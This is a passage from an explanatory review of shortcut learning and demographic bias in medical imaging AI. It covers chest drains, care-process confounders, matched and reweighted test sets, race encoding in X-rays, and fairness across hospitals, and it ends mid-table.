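### Newer models and other devices

Drains are easy for a network to recognise. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a detector designed by an AI coding agent and trained for 30 minutes on one graphics card found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate.

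Many recent models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and can then estimate how well an image fits a phrase such as "chest pneumothorax". *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these vision-language models on NIH images. Five detected pneumothorax better when a chest drain was present, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in MIMIC-CXR, so it had little performance to lose.

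Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller difference in one of the six, MedCLIP, after training a simple classifier on its internal representation. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains, because the researchers appear to have calculated the first AUC only among patients with drains. Relying on drains cannot raise the AUC when every X-ray has one. The drain labels were also doubtful. An automatic detector found drains in 46% of the X-rays without pneumothorax, which seems too many, but it missed drains in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

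Other equipment can act in the same way. Olesen and colleagues grouped X-rays by how well their network classified them for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. They noticed that the groups differed in how many images showed the cables of a heart monitor, and labelled 100 images from each:

| X-rays | Cables in the best-classified group | Cables in the worst-classified group |
|---|---|---|
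| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The network therefore seems to have treated heart monitor cables as evidence of atelectasis. A patient on a monitor is probably sicker than average, but the cables don't show whether a lung has collapsed. The researchers had no medical training and did not test what happens when the cables are removed.

A device can also be part of what a model is supposed to find. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a network to separate normal limb X-rays from abnormal ones. Its AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware, such as plates and screws, compared with 0.91 overall. If "abnormal" includes a surgically repaired bone, the metal is a correct reason for the label, but it would be misleading if the task were to find a new fracture.

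### Whether a drain is a spurious feature

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe the drain as having no causal link to the diagnosis, but the link is causal, and a causal link can still be spurious. The stronger objection to relying on a drain is that it appears only after the diagnosis.

Whether the drain is useful evidence depends on what the model is for. An emergency department looking for unnoticed pneumothoraces needs a model that can detect them when there is no drain. A researcher counting past cases in an archive could reasonably use drains, since they are good evidence that the patient had a pneumothorax at some point. A doctor deciding whether to remove a drain needs to know whether air remains in the chest. All of those patients have drains, so if a model uses the drain to predict air, its predictions would wrongly support leaving some drains in.

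A drain is imperfect evidence even of a past pneumothorax, because doctors also use drains to remove fluid from around the lungs. Among the CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax whom Olesen and colleagues examined, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had a drain.

Kina and Petersen treat the drain as something that changes the starting odds of disease, much as age does. If a training set has equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients and the 75% pattern described above, the chance of pneumothorax is 75% with a drain and 25% without. A network trained in the usual way learns both starting points. They can be put on an equal footing by dividing the odds that the network gives a patient by the odds of disease in that patient's group:

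adjusted odds = (*r* / (1 − *r*)) ÷ (*π* / (1 − *π*)),

where *r* is the network's score and *π* is the share of patients in the group who have the disease. Suppose a patient with a drain scores 0.75 and a patient without one scores 0.5. Their odds are 3 and 1, and the odds in their groups are 3 and 1/3, so the adjusted odds are 1 and 3. The adjusted scores are 0.5 and 0.75, which reverses the order of the two patients.

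Kina and Petersen fitted a somewhat more flexible version of this correction to their DenseNet. It raised the AUC of 0.23 to 0.73 and lowered the AUC of 0.995 to the same value. The network had evidently learned some real signs of pneumothorax but relied more on the drain. Both fitting the correction and using the corrected model require knowing which patients have drains. Classifiers built on two large pre-trained models performed better overall but also improved with the correction, so pre-training had not removed the problem.

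### Hip fractures and matched test sets

Unlike a drain, many care-process variables are not visible to someone looking at the image. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested which of 20 variables a network could predict from 23,602 hip X-rays taken at Mount Sinai in New York: whether the hip was fractured, five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about the care process.

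Models predicted all 20 variables from the images better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself. A model given only the care-process variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

The network's 0.78 could therefore have come from the fracture or from the circumstances of the X-ray. To separate them, Badgeley and colleagues used matched test sets, in which diseased and healthy cases have similar values of the suspected confounders. The method leaves the trained model alone and changes only the cases used to test it:

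1. Keep every fracture in the test set (207 X-rays in this study).
2. Compare each one with all the X-rays without a fracture, and calculate how much they differ on the chosen variables. For a category such as scanner model, the difference is 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they are not. For a number such as age, it is the gap as a fraction of the full range. The average over all variables is the total difference.
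3. Choose the most similar X-ray without a fracture as the control, and remove it from the pool so that it is not used twice.
4. Discard the X-rays that were not chosen, and calculate the AUC on the rest.

Suppose doctors mark 80% of orders for patients with fractures as a priority, and 30% of orders for other patients. A model that detects only priority orders has an AUC of ½(1 + 0.8 − 0.3), or 0.75. If controls are matched to fracture patients on priority, about 80% of the controls' orders are also priority orders, and this model's AUC drops to 0.5. A model that detects the fracture should do about as well as before.

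| Controls in the test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and care-process variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone, the more usual check, would have made the model look sound.

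This model's design made the result more likely. Badgeley and colleagues wanted to train many models quickly, so they shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the output to ten numbers. The scanner's model was the best predictor of eight of them. These steps may have removed much of the detail needed to see a fracture before the final classifier was trained, and that classifier had only 572 fractures to learn from.

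Matching can also make the task harder for a model that uses no shortcut. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, estimated each patient's risk from the discharge summaries of earlier hospital stays. These notes alone predicted a later label of pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.71. When they matched patients with and without a pneumothorax on this risk, the AUC of their image model fell from 0.879 to 0.722. The AUC fell significantly for all 13 labels they studied. But the matched controls had high-risk histories and may have had old damage that resembles the disease.

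They therefore tried a second method, which keeps every patient and changes how much each one counts. A patient's weight is

*w* = *P*(*Y* = *y*) / *P*(*Y* = *y* | *C* = *c*),

where *y* is the diagnosis and *c* is the risk estimated from the notes. If 5% of all patients have the disease and the notes put one patient's risk at 20%, that patient counts 0.05/0.20, or 0.25 times, if diseased and 0.95/0.80, or 1.19 times, if healthy. Surprising cases count more, and the notes no longer predict the diagnosis. With this method the AUC again fell for every label, but significantly for only six. Some of the larger drop after matching probably came from harder controls.

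Harder controls are a less convincing explanation for the hip fracture model's drop in performance. The model's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.52 when the researchers added variables such as the scanner and the order priority, which have little effect on how hard a fracture is to see.

### A fracture model that passed the same test

Badgeley and colleagues applied the same method to a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls. A network trained on ordinary hospital data does not necessarily depend on patient and care-process variables, even when it could use them.

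The Adelaide model was trained on twice as many images as the New York model, and 12% of them showed a fracture, compared with 3% in New York. All the Adelaide patients came from emergency departments, whereas the New York images also included inpatients and outpatients, and care-process variables were less strongly related to fracture in Adelaide. People had checked some of the Adelaide labels. The Adelaide system used one network to locate the hip joint and crop the image around it, and a second to examine the joint at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Matching was also a weaker test in Adelaide because fewer variables were available there.

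Passing this test does not rule out hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined the Adelaide model and found that it detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of those a radiologist had classed as subtle. The model did worse on this subset because the images were more difficult, not because it used a shortcut.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A model that relies on care-process variables can mislead a doctor even when its predictions are accurate. As with age, if doctors adjust the model's score for facts it already reflects, they count those facts twice.

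Suppose that 1 patient in 21 has a fracture, so the odds are 0.05, and that a recent fall multiplies the odds by 4. A doctor who knows about the fall marks the imaging order as a priority because of it. A model detects only the priority marking, nothing about the bone, and its positive result also multiplies the odds by 4. If the doctor treats this result as new evidence from the image, the odds become 0.05 × 4 × 4 = 0.8, a probability of 44%. The correct odds are 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, a probability of 17%, because the result reflects only the fall, which the doctor has already taken into account.

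Multiplying the two factors would be correct if they were independent among patients with the same diagnosis. Naive Bayes makes this assumption, and Badgeley and colleagues used it to imitate a doctor who doesn't know what a model's score is based on. Combining the image score with the patient variables this way gave an AUC of 0.84. A single model trained on both the image and the same variables, which could learn how they overlap, reached 0.86. With the care-process variables included, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91.

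These losses are small, and the combined score was still better than the patient facts alone. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it may not reflect errors like the one in the example, where a probability of 17% becomes 44%. The experiment also used a statistical rule instead of real doctors, who may give a model's score less weight.

Badgeley and colleagues see less of a problem when a model makes the decision alone, because nobody then adds the same facts again. For a model that advises a doctor, they suggest explicitly giving it the patient's details and reporting how much each contributed to the result. The doctor could then adjust the score for information the model was not given. For instance, if the model had raised a woman's risk because she was past menopause, the doctor could lower it to account for hormone replacement therapy.

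### The timing of laboratory tests

Decisions about care also leave traces in records that contain no images. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For each test, they compared how well the result and the timing predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later. Timing consisted of the hour and day of the order and, if the patient had had the same test before, the time since then.

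For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved predictions of three-year survival beyond those based on age, sex and race alone. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that hour. Doctors rarely order a blood test at 4 am unless the patient is seriously ill, which is why the hour predicts survival better than the result.

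The interval between tests is informative for the same reason. Patients with a normal white cell count less than a day after their previous test had a survival rate of 78.9%, while those with an abnormally high count after at least a year without a test had a rate of 95.3%.

Ordering a test, whatever its result, was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Most of these 233 were linked to lower survival, but 22 were linked to higher survival, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

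Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models, and a model that included diagnoses and medicines might gain less from timing. Part of the effect may be biological, since some laboratory values vary over the day. Researchers can also mistake the effects of care for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. The rhythm later turned out to come at least partly from staff testing the sickest patients more often.

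Unlike most researchers who study shortcuts, Agniel and colleagues object to treating these patterns as noise. The hour at which a doctor orders a test reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which the record may not otherwise contain. An insurer could use this timing to estimate life expectancy. It is less useful in a model meant to warn doctors about patients they have overlooked because, like a chest drain, it appears in the data only once a doctor is already concerned. The timing can also change when a hospital reorganises its laboratory or shifts, and Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on such patterns might work only at the two hospitals they studied.

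### Missing measurements

If ordering a test is informative, not ordering it is informative too. Suppose doctors order a blood test for 60% of patients who turn out to have an infection and 20% of those who don't. A model given only whether the result is missing would predict infection with an AUC of 0.70. In a hospital that gave everyone the test, its AUC would fall to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

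Even after developers fill in missing test results, a model may still be able to tell which tests a patient had. If they replace each missing result with the average, the model can learn that patients with exactly the average value were never tested. More elaborate methods can have a similar weakness. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate network to estimate any of 39 blood measurements that a patient lacked. According to the paper, its prediction model could still partly recover which values had been measured, and the paper reports control analyses of how much this contributed.

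Excluding patients with incomplete records biases a dataset towards sicker patients. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A model trained only on patients with plenty of data may therefore work poorly for patients whom doctors have barely begun to investigate.

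## Age, sex and race

Networks can predict a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from many kinds of medical image. This ability worries many researchers, but it does not by itself show that a network discriminates. The network would also have to use the trait when it diagnoses disease, and that use would have to cause more errors for some patients than for others. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a network might be able to identify every woman in a dataset and still not use sex when looking for pneumonia. It might also do worse on women without using sex, for example because doctors had treated them differently.

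### Recovering race from an X-ray

Radiologists generally believe that an X-ray does not show a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues tested this by training networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The chest X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and Emory University. A network trained on any one of these collections identified Black patients in the other two with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. Networks trained only to distinguish Black patients from White ones reached an AUC of 0.81 on mammograms and about 0.9 on X-rays of the neck and the hand.

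Such a network might recognise race indirectly, if the racial groups in the data differed in weight, say, or in the diseases they had. Gichoya and colleagues therefore tried to predict race from facts of this kind alone, and compared the results with those from images:

| Facts given to the model | AUC from the facts | AUC from images |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
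| Disease labels | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.65 | above 0.95 |

None of these facts predicts race nearly as well as the images do. The AUC for Black patients was also 0.95 among X-rays with no finding, where differences in disease should matter little. But when the researchers trained a network on data with diseases equally distributed, its AUC fell to 0.75. The paper's main text does not discuss this drop. Disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest, or equalising the diseases may have left fewer images for training.

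To find out where in the image the information was, they degraded the X-rays in several ways:

- Shrinking them to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and the prediction was still better than chance at 4 × 4 pixels.
- Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.
- Filtering out the broad shapes and keeping only the fine texture had little effect, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.
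- Clipping the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left an AUC of 0.96 for Black patients in MIMIC-CXR.
- Dividing the image into nine squares and using only one of them usually gave almost the same AUC as the whole image.

Racial information is present in nearly every part of an X-ray and at every level of detail, so developers cannot crop it out as they could a laterality marker. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that making a network "colorblind" by removing this information may be impossible in medical imaging.

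Gichoya and colleagues used labels that record how patients described their own race. They treat race as a social category and note that people vary more genetically within races than between them. They excluded Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them inconsistently. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues predicted race with an AUC of only 0.66, using 1,296 X-rays from one institution. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the earlier study's training method explains why its AUC was lower than theirs, but they did not have the data to check.

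*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared how well a large pre-trained model and three radiologists could identify patients' sex, age and race from 480 X-rays. The radiologists each had more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, but the model did better. The comparison favoured the model, because the layer that made its predictions had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had never practised the task.

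### What the networks may be detecting

Gichoya and colleagues argue that their networks did not depend on local habits in how staff take X-rays, because the networks could predict race at other hospitals and within a single hospital using one type of equipment. Neither test rules out that dependence. If staff at many hospitals image one racial group more often with portable machines, the view of the X-ray becomes a clue to race at all of them. Even with one type of equipment, staff can change a machine's settings from one patient to the next.

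*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that image acquisition settings affect the prediction of race, and that reducing their influence lowers underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to declare ill patients healthy more often in some groups than in others. Part of the problem is therefore an ordinary acquisition artifact, like those that distinguish hospitals and scanners. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since the settings can be one of several sources of the signal.

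In heart ultrasound, confounding seems to account for most of the signal. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues trained networks on 99,909 ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested them at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles (*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, 2022). The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85, age with an average error of about nine years, and race with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.71.

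Duffy and colleagues then trained networks to tell White patients from all others, while varying how many of each group were men. With equal numbers of men and women in both groups, the AUC was 0.57. It rose towards 0.84, the AUC for recognising sex itself, as they moved towards a dataset in which all White patients were men and all the others were women. An experiment with age gave a similar result. Changing the racial mix, however, hardly affected the prediction of sex or age. A model given only the patients' other illnesses could also tell White patients from others, with an AUC of 0.62.

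These results show that a network can appear to recognise race when it is recognising something else. Duffy and colleagues suggest that this also happens in other kinds of imaging, and they warn that careless reports of race prediction encourage the false idea that races are biologically distinct. But their explanation does not transfer easily to chest X-rays. Matching for sex left almost no racial signal in the ultrasound videos, whereas age, sex, disease and body size together account for only a small part of the signal in X-rays, and nobody has identified what accounts for the rest.

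### Information that a network contains but does not use

Gichoya and colleagues also found that they could predict race from the internal features of a network trained only to detect disease. Researchers usually test for this by replacing the network's final layer and training the new one to predict race, with all other weights frozen. If the new layer succeeds, the features contain information about race.

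Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that this test cannot show whether the original network used the information. The new layer learns its own weights, so it can combine the features differently from the disease layer. For example, a network might have just two features, *a* and *b*, with a disease score that depends on *a* + *b*, while a patient's sex determines *a* − *b*. A new layer could predict sex perfectly from these features, but if the sum and the difference are unrelated, the disease score contains no information about sex.

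Glocker and colleagues demonstrated the problem by applying the test to four networks, two of which had never seen a medical image. The AUCs for predicting race in CheXpert were:

| What the frozen network had learned before | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Recognising everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
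| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs predicted race as well as the one trained to detect disease, so an AUC of 0.78 is not evidence that training on disease taught a network anything about race. Glocker and colleagues compare the method to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, because a negative result would rule out use of the trait but a positive result does not show that the network uses it.

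The researchers proposed examining a network's features directly with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most. In a network trained to detect disease, the main direction separated ill patients from healthy ones. Younger patients clustered at the healthy end, but the researchers saw no separation by sex or race. They then trained a second network to predict disease, sex and race together. This network encoded sex and race strongly, but mostly in directions unrelated to disease, and it was no better at detecting disease than the first.

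This is evidence against heavy use of race, but a weak association would be hard to see in such plots. In statistical tests, the network's scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) had a different distribution in Black patients. The use of race may also vary between networks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports shifts between groups in the features of a large pre-trained model, in 10 of 12 comparisons across sex and race.

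*Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested general-purpose models on hand X-rays. Their age estimates were off by more than ten years on average, and most of the models guessed sex at about the rate of chance. The paper takes this as a sign that the models did not rely on age or sex to detect fractures. However, their internal features may still have contained information about age or sex that their answers to direct questions did not reveal.

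### Changing how much a network encodes

A more direct way to test for use is to change how much a network encodes a trait and check whether its diagnoses change. Brown and colleagues did this for age, using X-rays from the NIH and the diagnosis of pleural effusion. Their method, which they call shortcut testing, works as follows:

1. Give the network two final layers, one for the disease and one for age, which share all the earlier layers.
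2. Multiply the training signal from the age layer by a chosen factor before it reaches the shared layers. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode more about age, a negative factor makes them encode less, and a factor of zero gives an ordinary disease network.
3. Train many networks with different factors. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors and five random starting points for each, making 125 networks.
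4. Freeze each network and measure how accurately a new layer can predict age from its features.
5. Measure how strongly the network's sensitivity and false-alarm rate vary with age, and check whether this unfairness rises and falls with the amount of age information.

A network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, compared with 11.9 years for the ordinary effusion network and 13.6 years for always guessing the average age.

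Brown and colleagues ran the test on the original data and on two altered versions. They made the altered versions by removing patients, in one to widen the age difference between those with and without effusion and in the other to eliminate it. A negative correlation in the table means that networks with larger age errors, which encoded less about age, were fairer.

| Training data | Age difference between ill and healthy | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
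|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Skewed | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | Removed | 0.12 (not significant) |

The networks' use of age as a shortcut therefore depended on how strongly age was associated with the disease in training. The amount of age information in a network was a poor guide to its fairness. Among networks with an age error of about nine years, the average disparity per decade of age was 1.6% for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on skewed data. The skewed data also gave a slightly higher average AUC (0.901 against 0.882), so a developer who checked only the AUC would have preferred the less fair networks. Balancing the data did not lower the AUC, which was 0.883.

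The same test gave evidence that networks use race as a shortcut when detecting an enlarged heart in CheXpert chest X-rays. Networks that encoded more about race tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.47), and some of the fairer ones were just as accurate as the ordinary network.

Brown and colleagues found that a skin classifier was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but they do not attribute this unfairness to a shortcut. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the network encoded age strongly, yet its fairness did not vary clearly with the amount of age information. Acne may look different in older people, or the training set may have had too few examples of them. However, the correlation between age information and fairness was −0.18 (*p* = 0.07), not much weaker than the −0.22 (*p* = 0.02) that they count as evidence of a shortcut in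 the original X-ray data.

Shortcut testing shows whether a shortcut is present but not how large its effect is. It requires a record of each patient's age, sex or race and enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably.

### Experiments with skewed training data

Other researchers have looked for demographic shortcuts by making a disease more common in one group of the training data. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, used photoacoustic images of the calves of 147 people, some with peripheral artery disease. A network could tell men from women in these images with an AUC of 0.75. When the disease was more common in one sex during training, the networks' AUC on a balanced test set fell by up to 0.21. The greater the imbalance, the more the sexes differed in how often the networks missed the disease.

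As further evidence of a shortcut, Knopp and colleagues showed that features learned for diagnosis could be reused to predict sex, and vice versa. Glocker and colleagues' objection applies to that result but not to the losses on the balanced test, which show an effect on diagnosis itself.

Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, did a similar experiment with brain MRI scans. They first trained networks to recognise sex and race in three collections of scans from which software had removed the skull. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.87 to 0.94 for sex. For race, it was 0.97 to 0.99 for White people and 0.77 to 0.93 for Black people, of whom there were far fewer.

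Researchers trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in data where most patients with the disease were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other, then tested them on data with the pattern reversed. These networks performed considerably worse than networks trained and tested on similar mixtures, especially for people with Alzheimer's disease. An equivalent experiment with race produced a smaller drop, but there were too few Black participants to create an equally strong imbalance.

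Achara and colleagues also checked which brain regions the networks relied on. They ranked the regions by importance, then compared how the rankings for two other networks differed from the ordinary Alzheimer's network's ranking. One was trained on skewed data and the other to recognise sex or race. If the skewed network had learned a demographic shortcut, the two sets of differences should be similar. With one network design, the correlations between them were 0.85 and 0.59 for two datasets skewed by sex and 0.32 for the one skewed by race. Some correlation would appear anyway, because both sets of differences are measured from the same ordinary network. After a test that allowed for this, three of the six correlations across two network designs remained significant.

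Experiments like these show that networks will use sex when it predicts the disease well enough, but not how often this happens with the weaker correlations in ordinary hospital data.

Researchers can test a language model for demographic bias by changing the description of the patient. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, published in June 2026, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases, presenting each case with eight combinations of race and sex. Only the stated race and sex changed, so a consistent difference in accuracy between the versions must come from those traits.

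Across 123,552 responses, a basic prompt produced ten significant demographic differences, and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning produced none. The paper concludes that the differences fell disproportionately on Black patients, who had the lower accuracy in four of the ten. An even split among the four racial groups would have given 2.5, so this is weak evidence. The model was also told the patients' traits, and a model may respond differently to traits it can detect only in the image.

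### Missed diagnoses

Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether recognising race harmed anyone. Their concern came from earlier studies, including *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, which found that classifiers declared ill patients healthy more often for Black and female patients than for White and male ones. This error is particularly serious in a screening tool because the patient may then get no treatment.

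In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such gaps are related to how much a network encodes about patients. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic labels, four traits (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race), six training methods and a range of settings. For each network, they measured how well a new final layer could predict the trait and how much the rate of missed diagnoses differed between groups. For a disease label, this rate was the share of patients with the disease whom the network missed. For the label "no finding", it was the share of ill patients the network declared healthy.

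The gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 were as large as 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded more about a trait also tended to have larger gaps:

| Label | Trait | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

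Yang and colleagues interpret these correlations as a sign that the networks used demographic shortcuts, though they acknowledge that a network can encode a trait without using it. The correlations do not fully establish use, because the networks were trained with different settings, and a setting that changed what a network learned in general could have affected both the encoding and the gap between groups. The gaps between age groups also need careful interpretation, because even a model that uses age correctly will miss a larger share of ill patients in the age groups where a disease is rare.

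Part of a performance gap between groups can also come from the test data. Glocker and colleagues examined two networks at thresholds that mislabelled 20% of all patients with findings as healthy. The share was 23% for Black patients and 20% for White patients in CheXpert, and 25% and 19% in MIMIC-CXR. But the Black patients in these datasets were on average several years younger than the White patients, and disease rates also differed between the groups. They therefore drew new test sets in which the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease rates. The shares became 20% for both groups in CheXpert, and 21% and 20% in MIMIC-CXR.

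Resampling did not remove every difference. In CheXpert, the network detected 71% of pleural effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. Errors in the labels may be one cause. If doctors misdiagnose some groups more often, their errors enter the labels used for both training and testing, and choosing different test patients cannot correct them.

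### A gap between men and women caused by chest drains

A real performance gap between groups may not come from a demographic shortcut. Larrazabal and colleagues found that chest X-ray classifiers did better on men for some diseases and on women for others, even when the training data had equal numbers of both. Weng and colleagues later tested whether breast tissue obscuring the lungs in women's X-rays caused the gap, and concluded that it did not.

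Olesen and colleagues found a better explanation for the pneumothorax results. They used a slice discovery method, which searches for groups of similar images that a network classifies unusually well or badly. The method condenses the network's internal features to 128 numbers per image, then clusters the images with and without the disease separately. It ranks the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the network's score and the correct label. The best and worst clusters differed in how many patients had a chest drain.

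In the CheXpert images with drain labels, about half of the pneumothorax patients of each sex had a drain (50.5% of men and 50.2% of women). Among patients without pneumothorax, drains were more common in men (23.0%) than in women (14.7%). A model that detected only drains would therefore do better on women, even without information about patients' sex. Its AUC would be ½(1 + 0.502 − 0.147), or 0.68, for women and ½(1 + 0.505 − 0.230), or 0.64, for men.

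To test this explanation, Olesen and colleagues trained networks on ten different divisions of the data and compared their AUCs for men and women in CheXpert. With the natural distribution of drains, the difference between the sexes was significant (*p* < 0.001). When they chose test patients so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (*p* > 0.1). They conclude that reliance on drains caused a large part of the gap.

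If so, preventing the network from recognising sex would not close the gap, because it would still recognise drains. Reducing its reliance on drains might help both sexes. Olesen and colleagues contrast this with methods that only equalise performance across groups, which often work by making the model worse for the better-performing group.

They suspect that heart monitor cables, which their network seems to have used as a sign of atelectasis, cause a similar gap between the sexes in that diagnosis. But they compared how common the cables were in well-classified and badly classified images, not in men and women, so the evidence that the cables cause the sex gap is weaker.

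The drain explanation for pneumothorax also has limits, since a difference that is no longer significant may still exist. The best and worst clusters differed in patients' other illnesses as well as in drains, and the researchers did not examine whether those illnesses contributed. The result also depends on drain labels that came partly from people without medical training. Olesen and colleagues point out that people can see drains and cables in the images, and that a feature nobody can see would be much harder to identify from a cluster.

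### Why fairness at one hospital may not last at another

Yang and colleagues also tried to close the gaps in their networks. Some methods gave more weight to the groups with the most errors, and others trained the network not to encode the trait. Both kinds worked well on held-out images from the same hospital. An ordinary network's miss rate for an enlarged heart, for example, differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients, and the corrected networks closed this gap with a similar AUC.

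The correction worsened calibration, the agreement between a model's scores and the actual frequency of disease. About 70% of the patients that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.7 have the disease. For "no finding", networks with smaller gaps between groups in missed diagnoses had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. Some trade-off is unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group than another, because an imperfect model generally cannot have both equal error rates and equally accurate probabilities across groups.

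The researchers then tested the networks on images from five other collections. Networks with a high AUC in Boston usually also had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait they examined, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak. Across all 16, the correlation ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

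When a model is used at a new hospital, its error rate can rise more for one group than for another. A network trained on CheXpert misclassified ill men and women as healthy at rates that differed by 0.1 percentage points on CheXpert images. On MIMIC-CXR images, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

A correction can also fail when the patients change. If a disease is harder to see in the women at one hospital, a correction might raise women's scores to compensate. At a hospital where the disease is equally visible in both sexes, the same correction would make the network miss it more often in men than in women.

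Developers often have no data from the hospitals that will use their model, so Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose a network using only data from the original hospital, in Boston. Across 42 combinations of external collection, diagnosis and demographic trait, the networks that encoded the least about the trait had smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston. Networks trained not to encode the trait also did best on average. These results support removing demographic information, although the researchers add that this would be wrong where a trait really affects the risk of disease.

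None of these choices guarantees fairness at a new hospital. Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, told MIT News that hospitals should evaluate any outside model on their own patients and train models on their own data where they have enough (Trafton, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*).

### Disagreement over the role of race

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) challenges the idea that demographic encoding leads to unequal performance. Kim, Kim and colleagues examined 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR using the frozen features of six pre-trained models. For each trait, they calculated the part of the features that a linear model could predict from the trait, subtracted it, and trained a new disease classifier on what remained. If the AUC fell, the original classifier had depended on the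 trait or on something closely related to it.

| Trait | AUC for recognising the trait | Average fall in AUC for disease after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |
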